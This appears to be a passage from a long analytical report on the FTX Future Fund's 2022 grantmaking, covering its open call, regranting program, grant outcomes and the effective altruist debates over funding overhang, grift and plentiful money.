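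Another drawback of moving fast was that rejected applicants did not learn why the fund had turned them down. One person who had submitted two proposals received a rejection that did not identify which one it was for. In the discussion of his May post, Beckstead said that detailed feedback on more than 1,600 rejections would have significantly reduced what the fund could do that year, and that badly worded feedback could lead to public disputes or threats of lawsuits. Several commenters suggested using a few standard reasons written in advance, which would have taken less time. Even a brief reason might have helped some applicants submit better proposals, so giving none probably reduced the supply of good proposals later.

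In June the fund said it would not run another open call in the next few months, and would reconsider when it had more staff time and a more efficient process. It was still far below the $1 billion ceiling it had mentioned at its launch, so the pause is the clearest sign that its ability to judge applications limited what it could do.

### Staff-led grants

The staff made their own grants to projects they had come across and thought were good ideas, much as Beckstead had done at Open Philanthropy. Beckstead and colleagues had expected to find some good projects easily and get a good return on their time, but to have little room to expand the approach. They had also expected that other donors would have funded most of the best projects anyway. They wrote that these expectations had largely proved correct.

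The last expectation matters for absorptive capacity because, if another donor would have paid for a project, the Future Fund's grant gave the project nothing extra. The grant's effect then depended on what the other donor did with the money it saved. This channel accounted for more than half of the fund's total, which therefore probably overstates how much new money reached the fund's areas.

The largest staff-led grant, $15 million for Longview Philanthropy to distribute, also left most of the judging to someone else. The Future Fund described it as another experiment in regranting. Longview and the individual regrantors, who accounted for $31 million, chose or would later choose the recipients of about $46 million, a third of everything approved. The fund could count the $15 million as granted before Longview had found and judged projects for all of it.

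The channel included only one AI grant, so it shows very little about how quickly the staff could have found large AI safety projects if they had focused on them.

### Keeping the regrantors' names private

The fund published many of the regrantors' grants, but not a list of the regrantors. Brian Tan asked about this the day after the launch, in the comments on *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), and Aschenbrenner answered that the fund had no plans to publish the names for now. In the comments on the June report, a user called quinn asked for a list of regrantors sorted by subject so that applicants could write to them.

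Jeff Kaufman replied that with a public list, people seeking grants would overwhelm the regrantors. He also thought it would defeat the purpose of the program, which was to let people use what they knew about their own circles, not just to add grantmakers. Ryan Carey worried that it would make the system easy to exploit, because an applicant with a harmful project could go from one regrantor to the next and would need only one to say yes.

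A simple calculation shows why this is a serious problem. Suppose each regrantor has a 2% chance of mistakenly backing a particular harmful project, and that their mistakes are independent. If the applicant asks n regrantors, the chance that at least one says yes is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each regrantor independently had a 2% chance of mistakenly recommending a harmful project, the chance that at least one would recommend it would be 18% with ten regrantors and 87% with a hundred. The 2% is invented, and real regrantors' mistakes would not be fully independent because they would share some blind spots and some information. The fund's main protection against such mistakes was checking every recommendation for harm. Keeping the list of regrantors private also made it harder for an applicant to ask all of them.

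Gavin, another commenter, worried more about regrantors' social lives. In a community where friends are often colleagues, a known regrantor would have to wonder whether every new acquaintance was after money. A former grantmaker had told him they left the job partly because of flattery. Linch Zhang, who commented as Linch, shared the worry but was not sure regrantors would have it worse than people who already have prestige, connections or jobs to offer.

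Gavin also conceded that secrecy has its own risks, including nepotism, too little accountability, and pressure to spend time socializing in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many effective altruists live. He thought the open call had partly offset these risks by letting strangers apply, and wanted to know how the fund would now reach them. The open call had closed in March, and by June the fund had also dropped its public forms for recommending grants and expressing interest. For most of the Future Fund's existence, someone with a good AI safety project and no connections had no public way to apply. Linch pointed such people to the Long-Term Future Fund, a separate fund that took applications from the public.

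As a compromise, Gavin suggested that regrantors post anonymous descriptions of what they were looking for, with a form attached. This would have let strangers apply without exposing regrantors to constant requests, though each regrantor would have had more to read. Manifund, which has run a similar program since 2023, instead publishes the amount of each grant, the names of the regrantor and recipient, and the regrantor's reasons.

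### How much the fund's own verdicts are worth

Beckstead and colleagues were most enthusiastic about regranting. They thought that they would not otherwise have known about most of the grants it produced, and that these were about as good as grants from the other channels. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, which they said went somewhat worse than expected. The open call took about twice as long as they had hoped, and they estimated that their other activities produced more than twice as much value in the same amount of time.

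Since the average regrant was less than half the size of the average open-call grant, regranting must have taken less than a quarter as much staff time per grant. Some of that time had gone into setting up the program between January and April, so the staff expected the figure to improve. However, the comparison seems to cover only staff time. Dominik Peters asked in the comments whether the estimate for the open call's value included regrantors' hours, and Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that open calls also take a lot of applicants' time. Regranting may have used as much skilled work in total, with more of it done outside the fund. That still helped the fund, which was short of time. The effect on the wider field depends on what the regrantors would otherwise have been doing.

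The fund said it would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by dollar value, even without giving regrantors special deference. This was its most specific evidence about their quality. But 11 grants of $500,000 or more accounted for $23 million of the $31 million regranted, so the percentage mostly reflects those grants. The other 20% comes to about $6 million, and all the regrants below $500,000 were worth only $8 million or $9 million, so the staff could in principle have had doubts about most of the smaller grants and still reported the same percentage. The 110 regrants under $50,000, many of which paid for students and people changing careers, hardly affect it.

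The 80% figure also measures how much the staff and regrantors agreed, not how well the grants turned out. It is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that regrantors were not wasting money by the staff's standards. But if the staff judged AI projects poorly, a regrantor who agreed with them would have been wrong too. High agreement also suggests that regrantors contributed more by finding projects than by making choices the staff would not have made.

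Few of the fund's decisions came with a numerical estimate that anyone could check later. In the discussion of his May post, Beckstead said the staff did rough cost-effectiveness calculations mainly when they disagreed about a large grant or about whether to fund an area, which was a minority of cases. For other decisions they relied more on whether the problem was important, whether the plans were concrete and whether the budget was growing too fast. By June they were still working on a standard method for estimating cost-effectiveness, so the fund had approved $132 million without an explicit funding bar for its marginal grants.

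The staff wrote these verdicts about their own programs within four months of the launch, when hardly any projects had results. They acknowledged this by marking several of the favorable verdicts as too early to tell. They were also frank about what had gone badly, which makes the favorable verdicts a little more credible. The verdicts are fairly good evidence about staff time and speed, which the staff had seen directly, but weak evidence about whether the money was well spent.

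### Proposals for measuring the grants' effects

Less than a day after the June report appeared on the forum, Parker Whitfill asked in the comments how the fund planned to measure the effects of its grants. He proposed three methods, each of which would require someone to assess both funded and unfunded applicants a few years later.

The first was a regression discontinuity design, which Jacob and Lefgren used to compare applicants who narrowly won NIH grants with those who narrowly missed out. This method requires the funder to score applications and fund those above a cut-off.

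The open call's first scores would not have been enough for this, because the fund had no cutoff score above which it approved applications, and it rejected about 82% of those that scored 6 or more. An evaluator would have needed votes or scores from the final stage. The open call also produced only 15 AI grants, and research results are very uneven, so one outstanding project on either side of the line could decide the comparison.

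Whitfill's second idea was to use the randomness in how the fund had picked its regrantors to test whether certain kinds of grantmakers, such as those who prefer to give larger amounts, make better grants. Economists do something similar with courts that assign cases to judges at random. Some judges are stricter than others, so similar defendants receive different sentences by chance, and researchers can follow what happens to them.

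The Future Fund's randomization was more limited. It partly randomized who took part and in which version of the program, but it did not assign applicants to regrantors, who looked for projects themselves. Comparing people who received a budget by chance with people who could only recommend grants would have shown whether having a budget leads to better grants, but not how a grant affected its recipient or whether generous regrantors do better than cautious ones.

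The third method, approving some grants at random, would have given the clearest answer. If the fund had used a lottery only for borderline applications, it would have lost little, because the staff could not tell which of those were better anyway. The lottery would also have spared them some of the debates that slowed the open call. But a single round would have produced too small a sample, so the fund would have needed to repeat the lottery over several rounds.

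Nobody seems to have carried out any of the three. The staff had planned to review the regranting program more systematically in October, but they resigned on 10 November, apparently without publishing a review. Many recipients' names are public, so outsiders can still look up what became of them. But the fund never published a list of the applicants it narrowly rejected, so outsiders can't compare the two groups.

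## Whether good projects and people ran short

By mid-June 2022 the Future Fund's regrantors had left more than two thirds of their money unspent, and its staff had turned down 96% of open-call applications. Both figures could be due to overworked or cautious grantmakers, or to a shortage of projects worth funding, which many effective altruists already believed existed.

The supply of fundable work consists of projects that would meet a funder's standards in a given period and have people able to carry them out. It can grow when existing groups hire, when founders start new organizations, and when people train as researchers or move from other fields. These depend on each other, because a new researcher needs a group to join, and a group can take on beginners only if someone experienced has time to supervise them. A field can therefore have far more job seekers than jobs and still be short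 of experienced people.

### The belief that money had outgrown people

The best-known estimate is from *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), which Benjamin Todd wrote for 80,000 Hours, the career advice organization he co-founded. He put the money committed to effective altruist causes at about $46 billion, including $16.5 billion from the founders of FTX. That total had grown by roughly 37% a year since 2015, while the community had about 7,400 active members and was growing by 10% to 20% a year. Donors were spending about $420 million a year, around 1% of what they had committed. Todd called the excess a funding overhang.

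He illustrated the idea with some partly made-up numbers. Suppose donors can spend 2% of their capital every year forever, and 30% of the community works in jobs that these donors pay for, at $100,000 each. The money left over each year is

0.02 × capital − 0.3 × people × $100,000

Todd's 2015 figures of $10 billion and 2,500 people make this $125 million, and his 2021 figures of $50 billion and 7,500 people make it $775 million. Without the FTX founders' $16.5 billion, the 2021 result would still be $445 million, so the argument didn't depend on FTX.

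Todd's estimate depended on counting only community members as people the money could employ. He acknowledged that donors can also pay university researchers and other outsiders, but thought the real harm of an overhang was missing out on projects that only people who share the movement's outlook would do well. He also warned that his figures were extremely rough and mostly off the top of his head, and he gave no separate figure for AI safety.

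Todd gave a more useful account of which people were scarce, naming researchers who could think up large projects, managers who could run them, and grantmakers who could judge them. He typically valued one more person in such a role above an extra donor giving $3 million a year. But he estimated that only about 240 supporting roles opened each year, for perhaps 1,000 people early in their careers who wanted one. There were too few leaders to create more of these jobs.

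When the Future Fund launched, a commenter on the announcement asked what it would add, since Open Philanthropy already seemed to have more money than projects and the two funders' interests overlapped. The fund replied that its outlook was very similar to Open Philanthropy's, but that its open call and regrantors might launch projects that would not have happened otherwise. It also agreed with another commenter, Jonas, that more grantmakers would help. It did not dispute that money was already plentiful. The fund was betting that good projects were missing because nobody had looked for them or encouraged people to start them.

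### The case against a shortage of people

Groups with plenty of money and too few people should be recruiting hard. *Have You Tried Hiring People?*, an early 2022 forum post that reproduces a long debate between blog commenters, argues that some were not. The main example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups. One commenter, Melvin, pointed out that MIRI had announced on its website that it was hiring less than in recent years and expected would-be research fellows to attend a workshop before applying. Another, Froolow, looked for these workshops and found none listed after 2018. Froolow thought a search firm would cost at most $100,000 per hire, which is trivial for a field with billions of dollars.

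Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked in the field, replied that MIRI had a great deal of money and badly wanted more useful research. He gave several reasons why money had not bought it. An expert has to read alignment research closely to tell whether it is good, so each new researcher takes up some of the existing researchers' time. The best researchers may be many times as productive as merely good ones. And few people seemed willing to work on the problem just for the salary. He had also heard that Open Philanthropy once tried recruiting through LinkedIn and failed.

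The critics showed that at least one well-funded group was not recruiting the way a company short of staff would, but not that ordinary recruiting would have found people who could do the work. Kokotajlo admitted that he didn't really understand the problem. His point about experts' time probably matters most for the Future Fund, because a higher salary attracts more applicants without giving anyone more hours to judge or supervise them. Similarly, one reply in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a discussion of why strong candidates struggle to find jobs in the field, is that an organization can work on a badly neglected problem and still lack the management capacity to absorb more staff.

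Todd stopped using the word "overhang" a few months after publishing his estimate. In *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'*, Todd (2022) later argued that the term makes people think there is a correct amount of money, when more money is always useful but has diminishing returns. He preferred to ask how far the funding bar had moved. He guessed that the last longtermist grant worth making achieved 10 units of good per dollar in 2015, 2 at the height of the boom, and 3 by July 2022. If that is roughly right, funders had not run out of projects, but their marginal dollar at the height of the boom did a fifth as much good as in 2015.

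Owen Cotton-Barratt thought the old term "funding overhang" was worth keeping. *What I mean by "funding overhang"* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) describes a flow of people willing to do projects and a flow of money available to pay for them. In an overhang, an extra qualified person usually finds funding and adds to the work done. Extra money hardly changes how many people are employed, although it may raise their pay. He believed longtermist work had been in this state for some time. He did not conclude that donations were useless, because donors could save the money until the field had more people.

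Todd and Cotton-Barratt disagreed mostly about vocabulary. In the comments on Todd's post, Cotton-Barratt distinguished the value of having more money from the value of spending more immediately, which he thought was very low for some key work. Absorptive capacity concerns only immediate spending. Both men therefore gave the Future Fund reason to expect its marginal grants to achieve much less than its best ones, though neither had measured this.

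Some groups can also lack money even when their cause has enough overall. *We need more nuance regarding funding gaps* argues this from experience with new charities, some of which got nothing even though everyone thought their area had plenty of funding. Large funders often prefer large organizations, and in an area with only a few funders, a group gets nothing if they all dislike its approach. AI safety had few large funders in 2022, so regrantors with small budgets and different tastes could be useful there even if the field had enough money overall.

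### What the open call showed about founders

In the discussion of Todd's post, Matt Boyd suggested that unspent money might prompt people to come up with more projects. The Future Fund's open call tried to make this happen on a large scale. The fund especially hoped to attract technology founders who had read *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's future, and might start something if the fund made it easy.

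The FTX Future Fund reported in June that its open call had done worse than expected at finding unfamiliar people and projects, and that most of the applications it found interesting came from people already in its fields or in effective altruism. The call turned up as many unfamiliar biosecurity projects as the staff had expected, but fewer in other areas. Its 16 biosecurity grants were worth $12 million, against $5 million for its 15 AI grants. Todd had suggested the year before that biosecurity had an advantage because donors could fund an existing conventional research community, whereas AI safety had to build its own.

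An anonymous commenter on the June report objected that the call had been open for only three weeks. The commenter argued that someone outside the community with a full-time job would need longer to develop a coherent plan, so the result should not change anyone's mind much. Another commenter did not hear about the fund until mid-April, after the call had closed, despite following Bankman-Fried on Twitter, having links to effective altruism and applying for a different fellowship at the time.

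This objection is strong. Three weeks is enough to write up an existing plan, so the deadline favored people already in the field. The staff complained that many applications were too vague and said they would rather see first drafts and prototypes, but a newcomer could hardly have built a prototype between 28 February and 21 March. The more than 1,700 applications show that plenty of people wanted money, but not how many capable founders would have come forward if given six months.

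Regranting is a partial check, because regrantors approached people individually. The fund reported that regranting was bringing in projects started by founders its staff had not known about, whose earlier work looked impressive. One regrantor said that a first grant had persuaded someone from the startup world to create a nonprofit. The staff said it was too early to judge these results, but the results suggest that some of the missing founders existed and needed a personal invitation. The fund planned to recruit founders directly later that year, which would have been a better test than the open call, but it collapsed without reporting any results.

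The open call also brought in requests for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. The staff had wanted projects that would start no larger than necessary and grow once they had proved successful. They got "massive project applications but not really the massively scalable project applications" they had hoped for. The fund was partly responsible for the large requests, because it had advertised its interest in projects that could spend such sums and asked applicants how much money a year their project could use at its maximum scale. The requests are therefore little evidence of how realistic the applicants were. The lack of small projects with a credible way to grow is more informative, and it matches Todd's view that people who could design and run large projects were scarce.

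### What became of eight grants

The fund described each of these eight grants and investments in its June report. The amounts are what it promised.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | $5M | Elicit, an AI research assistant | Became a separate company in 2023 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $5M | Scholarships and a summer program for high school students | Closed in 2023 |
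| Swift Centre | $2M | A director and a team of forecasters | Opened and published forecasts |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell | $1.5M | Alignment theory | Open Philanthropy also funded his research |
| Manifold Markets | $1M | A play-money prediction market | Built the site and a nonprofit offshoot |
| ML Safety Scholars | up to $490,000 | A summer course for students | 63 graduates, then discontinued |
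| AI Impacts | up to $250,000 | A survey of AI researchers | Ran the survey in 2022 |
| Thomas Kwa | $37,500 | AI safety research | Later led a well-known study at METR |

Together they account for about $15 million, or 12% of the money the fund had approved by June, but only eight of its 262 grants and investments. They are a favorable sample, because the fund had picked them out as interesting, exciting or representative. Successful recipients are also easier to trace than people who quietly gave up. Even if the eight had been chosen at random and all had succeeded, the failure rate across the whole portfolio could still be as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level. And success doesn't show that the Future Fund's money was necessary, since another donor might have paid.

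The AI Impacts survey is the clearest case of an existing group turning money into work quickly. The group reused its 2016 questionnaire in summer 2022 and received 738 responses from researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Journalists and politicians have since cited the surveys many times. But Open Philanthropy was also funding AI Impacts that summer, so the survey might well have gone ahead anyway.

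Ought was also an established group. The fund supported its work on Elicit in the hope that it would help people supervise AI systems by checking each step of their reasoning, not just the final answer. In 2023 Elicit became an independent company and raised $9 million from investors. This is good evidence that the team could build a product people wanted, but much weaker evidence about alignment, which was the reason for the grant. It also suggests that Elicit could eventually have found money elsewhere.

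Levine's grant brought an established mathematician further into AI safety, which is the fastest way to add a senior researcher. Future Fund staff singled it out as the notable AI project they might not have considered without the open call. Open Philanthropy's *Cornell University AI Safety Research* records another $342,645 for the same professor's alignment research, less than a quarter of the Future Fund's $1.5 million. A second funder thought the work worth supporting, at least on a smaller scale, but its approval is a judgment about the researcher and doesn't show what the first grant produced.

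ML Safety Scholars, which tried to produce new researchers, has the most detailed record. The Center for AI Safety ran this online course in machine learning and AI safety in the summer of 2022, mostly for undergraduates. Woodside, who managed the program, reports in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that more than 450 people applied and the center admitted just over 100, each with a $4,500 stipend. Sixty-three graduated and 41 dropped out, and the organizers suspected 19 students of plagiarism. Woodside found good teaching assistants much easier to hire than expected.

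The field was not short of people at this level. Most graduates told the organizers that they would not have taken part without the stipend, so the money increased the number of people in training. This doesn't fit Cotton-Barratt's description of an overhang, in which extra money affects pay more than the number of people, although he was writing about qualified people and these students were beginners. The program was less successful at reaching newcomers. About 90% of the graduates had already had contact with effective altruism or AI safety, and two thirds had read a book on the subject.

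It was also hard to tell in advance who would do well. Among the graduates, Woodside found that grades were not significantly linked to earlier courses in machine learning or advanced mathematics, or to the organizers' scores for their applications. This suggests that a funder paying for hundreds of trainees would not know which of them to support next. But the comparison leaves out everyone who dropped out or never got in, so it doesn't show that selection was useless.

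The center later estimated what the course had achieved in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which measures programs in quality-adjusted research years. One equals a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability on a topic as relevant to safety as making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. Work by better researchers or on more relevant topics counts for more, and later work counts for less.

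| Program | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One outstanding scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One outstanding PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

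The course scored badly mainly because it made little difference to what its students would go on to research, as one would expect if most of them were already interested in AI safety. The center replaced it with another course, Intro to ML Safety, which it expected to be more cost-effective.

These estimates rest largely on guesses. In the model, research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, so a year of work done eight years from now counts as 0.8⁸, or about 0.17 of a year. This lowers the score of any program for young students, though changing the rate has little effect on the ranking. The model also counts the scientist and the PhD student as ten times as able as the average machine learning researcher, and the field may lack such people. But the low score for the center's own course is more believable because the center had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

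The best-rated program in the table, undergraduate stipends, was also the smallest. The stipends may be excellent value at $50,000 and much worse at $5 million, because they work only if experienced researchers can supervise the students. Atlas, by far the largest program, had the lowest score. A funder trying to spend $100 million would find it much easier to make grants like the one to Atlas than small ones like the stipends.

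The Future Fund called Atlas a clear example of the scalable projects it wanted to see. Atlas brought talented high school students to California for a summer program and offered scholarships of $50,000. The forum post *Atlas Fellowship* asked why teenagers needed so much money when two older summer camps, SPARC and ESPR, already attracted very able students without it. According to EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*, the fellowship was winding down by November 2023, about a year and a half after the fund praised it. Its organizers explained that the funding situation had changed, the programs had achieved less than they expected, and some of the staff thought they would do more good by working on AI safety themselves.

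The model probably underestimates Atlas. It counts only technical AI safety research, while Atlas had wider aims, and the modelers had not discussed their numbers with its main organizers. But the organizers' disappointment supports the low estimate. FTX's collapse can't be the whole explanation, because Open Philanthropy's *Atlas Fellowship* lists three grants totaling $8.8 million, including $2 million in 2023. Two large funders had backed the same expensive idea, so the mistake, if it was one, did not come only from the Future Fund's haste.

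The fund's support of founders produced more results. It invested $250,000 in Manifold Markets at first and another $750,000 on condition that the company raised the same amount elsewhere, which meant the fund was not the only judge of the project. A separate $500,000 grant for prediction markets that pay out to charity led Manifold to set up the nonprofit that became Manifund, which now makes AI safety grants. The Swift Centre also got started, and hired forecasters to explain their reasoning as well as give probabilities. Its launch is easier to verify than the value of its forecasts, which depends on whether they improve anyone's decisions.

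The smallest grant in the table may have been the best value. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research and was later lead author on METR's 2025 study of how long a task AI agents can complete, now a standard measure of AI progress. If research careers are as unequal as Kokotajlo supposed, one such result could justify dozens of small grants that produced nothing useful. But nobody has published the results of the other career grants, and Kwa might have reached METR without this one.

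Recipients remember the fund differently. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, praises it for moving fast, working in public and having an exceptional small team. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a freelance researcher, received $33,000 in the summer of 2022 to find or train people who could do work like hers. By the time FTX collapsed, her project had ended and she had spent about 80% of the money. She has since written that FTX paid for a lot of stupid things as well as a long list of good ones, and that she could not justify keeping what was left of the stolen money. Both can be right, because Chen is mainly describing how the fund treated applicants and Van Nostrand is mainly describing where its money came from. Neither tried to measure what the grants as a whole achieved.

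## What plentiful money did to motives and trust

Grantmakers in a small field with little money can rely heavily on trust, because they often know the applicants, or know someone who does, and few people would choose the field for the pay. When grants become large and common, more people apply for the money itself, and grantmakers have to spend time identifying them. A field may therefore be able to absorb less money than one would estimate by counting its good projects.

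An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a grantmaker approves half of the sincere applicants and is fooled by one in ten of the insincere ones. If there are r insincere applicants for every sincere one, the share of grants that goes to insincere people is

r / (r + 5)

Suppose a grantmaker funds half of sincere applicants and a tenth of insincere ones. With 200 sincere applicants and 20 insincere ones, about 2% of grants go to people who only want the money. If bigger grants attract 300 sincere applicants and 600 insincere ones, that share rises to 29%, or 60 of 210 grants, even though the grantmaker judges people as well as before. Interviews and references might catch most of those 60, but at ten hours for each of the 210 grants, they would take 2,100 hours, more than a full working year for one person.

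Nobody measured r for the Future Fund. In the spring of 2022, though, effective altruists argued at length on their forum about how the new money was affecting them. They were mostly discussing the movement as a whole, but AI safety relied on the same funders and many of the same people. Some thought lavish spending looked bad and would put off recruits. Others thought the money biased the judgment of people who received it, or attracted grifters, who pretend to share a funder's goals. The evidence differs for each of these claims.

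### How the spending looked

In March, Nathan Young (2022) described his unease in *I feel anxious that there is all this money around*. He had lived on about $12,000 a year for several years after university and found it surreal that he could now apply for five times as much. He thought most of his feelings were not rational. He had seen little evidence of lower standards for the Future Fund's main grants, although $10,000 seemed easier to get than a year earlier, and several people had contacted him about regranting. This fits the fund's record of rejecting nearly all open-call applications while approving many small regrants after a light review.

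In April George Rosenfeld wrote that people kept asking him whether weekend retreats for students and flights to conferences were good uses of charitable money. He thought most of them probably were, but he said they looked wasteful and self-serving, a complaint he had heard from committed members of the movement as well as critics. Benjamin Todd replied that frugality used to be a hard-to-fake sign of altruism and no longer worked as one.

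The only figures in that discussion came from a Harvard student group's survey at its spring retreat. The 18 people who answered rated their discomfort with the spending at 3.1 out of 10 on average, and nobody suggested spending less next time. But they had chosen to attend a free retreat, so the survey missed anyone the spending had put off. Another commenter, who hired people, said candidates asked why the pay wasn't far above market rates more often than they asked why it was so high.

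Pay also affects how much money a field can absorb, because money that only raises the pay of existing staff buys no extra work. A commenter on Young's post pointed out that Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities, had only just raised its director's salary to about $94,000, while the AI safety group Redwood Research was advertising mid-level jobs at $100,000 to $170,000. Redwood had to compete with technology companies for staff, so its higher pay probably brought in some people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere.

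### Effects on judgment

Rosenfeld also worried that the money biased people's thinking. He imagined a first-year student who reads a free book about effective altruism and then learns that organizations will pay for running a longtermist student group and for trips to conferences around the world. The student has little reason to look hard for flaws in longtermism. Rosenfeld had met several organizers who weren't convinced by it but pursued the funding anyway. He also cited psychology research in which financial incentives changed people's moral judgments. That research makes some bias likely, but it can't show how large it was in 2022.

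Two later admissions are better evidence than the rumors of the time because both people were describing themselves. Young recalled in 2025 that even after the crash he was reluctant to insult Bankman-Fried, in case Bankman-Fried became powerful again. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, Abraham Rowe (2026) says that about six months before FTX collapsed, he drafted a critical post about the congressional campaign of Carrick Flynn, whom Bankman-Fried supported. He never published it, which he regrets. These are only two cases, but there may have been many more, since people who keep quiet leave few traces.

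Plentiful money can also impair judgment when nobody is flattering a donor. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, wrote in a memo that he had started asking which plans could absorb all this money instead of which were most likely to succeed. He thought the switch had made him worse at solving the problem. The Future Fund had invited applicants to make the same switch when it asked them about maximum scale.

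### Grift

In April, the forum user CitizenTen (2022) warned in *The vultures are circling* that word of easy money had spread. CitizenTen repeated remarks from people who said they had won grants by pretending to care about a cause, and had also heard of chat servers devoted to gaming the application process. When asked for evidence, CitizenTen admitted having only hearsay and anecdotes. In the post, CitizenTen conceded that this was not yet a real problem and that sincere people still far outnumbered the rest. CitizenTen also rejected the obvious remedies of stricter standards, tests of loyalty to effective altruism, and fewer grants to the young, because these would make funders as cautious as everyone else.

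Ben Kuhn argued in May that grift was the biggest risk. If grifters simply took half the money, he reasoned, the movement would do half as much good, which would be bearable when the best projects do many times more good than typical ones. But he thought they would also gain power and control what other people heard. He compared this to large companies, where managers who care mainly about promotion prefer to work with one another and tend to outcompete those who care about the company. He expected that, without countermeasures, the share of grift would end up closer to 100% than to 50%.

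Kuhn had little direct evidence. He had heard second-hand remarks like CitizenTen's, and he had met one recipient of a large grant who admitted that the project had a weak case by the donors' own standards, though Kuhn still expected it to do a lot of good. One commenter objected that grantees have to show results to get more money. This protects funders only if they can tell good results from bad ones, which is difficult in AI safety. Others doubted that many grifters think of themselves as grifters. Someone whose project is failing may start by being slightly dishonest to keep it going. This seems more plausible than a large number of con artists, and checks on new applicants wouldn't catch it, because the person was sincere when they applied.

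Habryka expected that within five years some people would work full-time on getting money, power or status out of the movement's leaders. He compared this to academia, where researchers in competitive fields had told him that around half of their lunch conversations were about impressing grant and tenure committees. One reply was that this can be healthy, since a charity may improve by working hard to earn a recommendation from GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. But GiveWell can draw on trials and mortality data, while an AI safety funder mostly has to judge whether a research idea sounds promising, which is much easier to fake.

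Records from the time contain little evidence of widespread grift. The closest case is the suspected plagiarism on the ML Safety Scholars course, but students also plagiarize in courses that don't pay them. In the open call, a quick first reading ruled out most applications, so any insincere ones among them took little of the fund's time. Small regrants were more vulnerable to grift, but neither CitizenTen nor Kuhn named anyone who had taken Future Fund money for AI safety and done nothing with it.

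### MacAskill's case for spending more

MacAskill (2022), in *EA and the current funding situation*, accepted many of these worries but thought the movement was more likely to fail by doing too little. He was helping to run the Future Fund at the time, though he wrote in a personal capacity. He argued that leaving a good project unfunded does as much harm as losing the same opportunity through bad spending, but almost nobody notices. People criticize organizations that perform badly but rarely criticize anyone for not founding one that should have existed.

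He also thought that spending such sums well would be very hard. Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang were worth about $30 billion on paper, which would earn $1.5 billion a year at a 5% return. If the Future Fund gave away $300 million in 2022, $1.2 billion of that return would go unspent and the fortune would keep growing. The Gates Foundation gave away about $6 billion a year, more than any other foundation, yet the wealth behind it, including Warren Buffett's pledge, had more than tripled since 2000, to $316 billion. To spend all of it within 50 years, the foundation would have to give away more than $17 billion a year.

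With so much money available, MacAskill thought funders should often just try things. He imagined 100 grants of $100,000 each, 99 of which achieve nothing. The remaining grant leads the funder to a project that can use $100 million and does 20% more good per dollar than the funder's marginal grant. That discovery is worth an extra $20 million, twice the $10 million spent on the trials.

The arithmetic is right, but the trials cost more than they gain if the successful project can use less than $50 million. The Future Fund received plenty of requests for less than that, but few from projects that could believably grow to use that much. The funder also has to recognize the one success among 100 grantees, all of whom want to be that one. So the argument is weakest where results are hard to check, as they are in much of AI safety.

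MacAskill's argument for spending on recruitment has held up less well. He calculated that a $200 place at an introductory retreat would pay for itself if it had a one in 500,000 chance of producing someone who gave $100 million. As evidence that such donors turn up, he said the movement had raised more than $30 billion by spending about $200 million. Most of the $30 billion was apparently the FTX fortune, which was gone six months later. However, he had thought the return would be well over ten to one even without another success like FTX.

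To reduce the dangers of spending, MacAskill proposed less extravagance, a wider range of funders, and more willingness to close weak projects. He praised No Lean Season, a development charity that shut down and explained why after a trial found it had less effect than hoped. Habryka complained that the essay mostly passed over deliberate deception, which he considered the largest risk. MacAskill mentioned that FTX might crash but did not ask whether its money had been honestly earned, and he held up Bankman-Fried's modest car as an example to others. 80,000 Hours' repost of the essay, *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (2022), carries a notice from that November withdrawing the organization's past praise of Bankman-Fried. Young, CitizenTen, Rosenfeld and Kuhn didn't ask in their posts where the money came from either. Professional investors also missed the fraud, so gratitude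 for grants can't fully explain why these writers missed it.

MacAskill and his critics disagreed mainly about which mistake was more likely, but it also matters which is easier to undo. A funder that holds back can usually spend the money later, while a field may not regain lost trust. MacAskill himself listed lasting damage to the movement's culture among the strongest reasons against scaling up quickly. The risk of such damage favors patience, unless advanced AI arrives so soon that money saved for later is worth little, as many AI safety donors feared.

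### The return of the argument

FTX's bankruptcy cut the discussion short. Jenn (2025) reopened it in *The funding conversation we left unfinished* in December 2025, when people expected Anthropic's staff to start giving away large sums. Jenn worried more about who would join or leave the community because of the money than about whether good charities could use it. Another commenter was more concerned that groups would avoid criticizing the AI companies their donors worked for.

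One reader thought the discussion was premature. The reader gave about a 50% chance each to Anthropic going public within two years, its rich employees then giving heavily to effective altruist funds, and worrying in advance being useful. Together, these estimates gave the discussion about a one in ten chance of being worth having, though the reader called the numbers arbitrary. The reader also argued that very rich donors usually run their own giving and that the community could adapt once the money started to arrive.

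The reader backed this with a $10 bet, to be settled at the end of 2026. The reader loses only if three things all happen: Anthropic goes public and stays above $200 billion, its staff give more than $100 million in new money to effective altruist funds during 2026, and a survey or panel credits this discussion with reducing corruption. Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, and its founders' pledges were worth $112 billion at the offer price. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, so the reader may well win the bet, even though the wealth arrived sooner than the odds implied.

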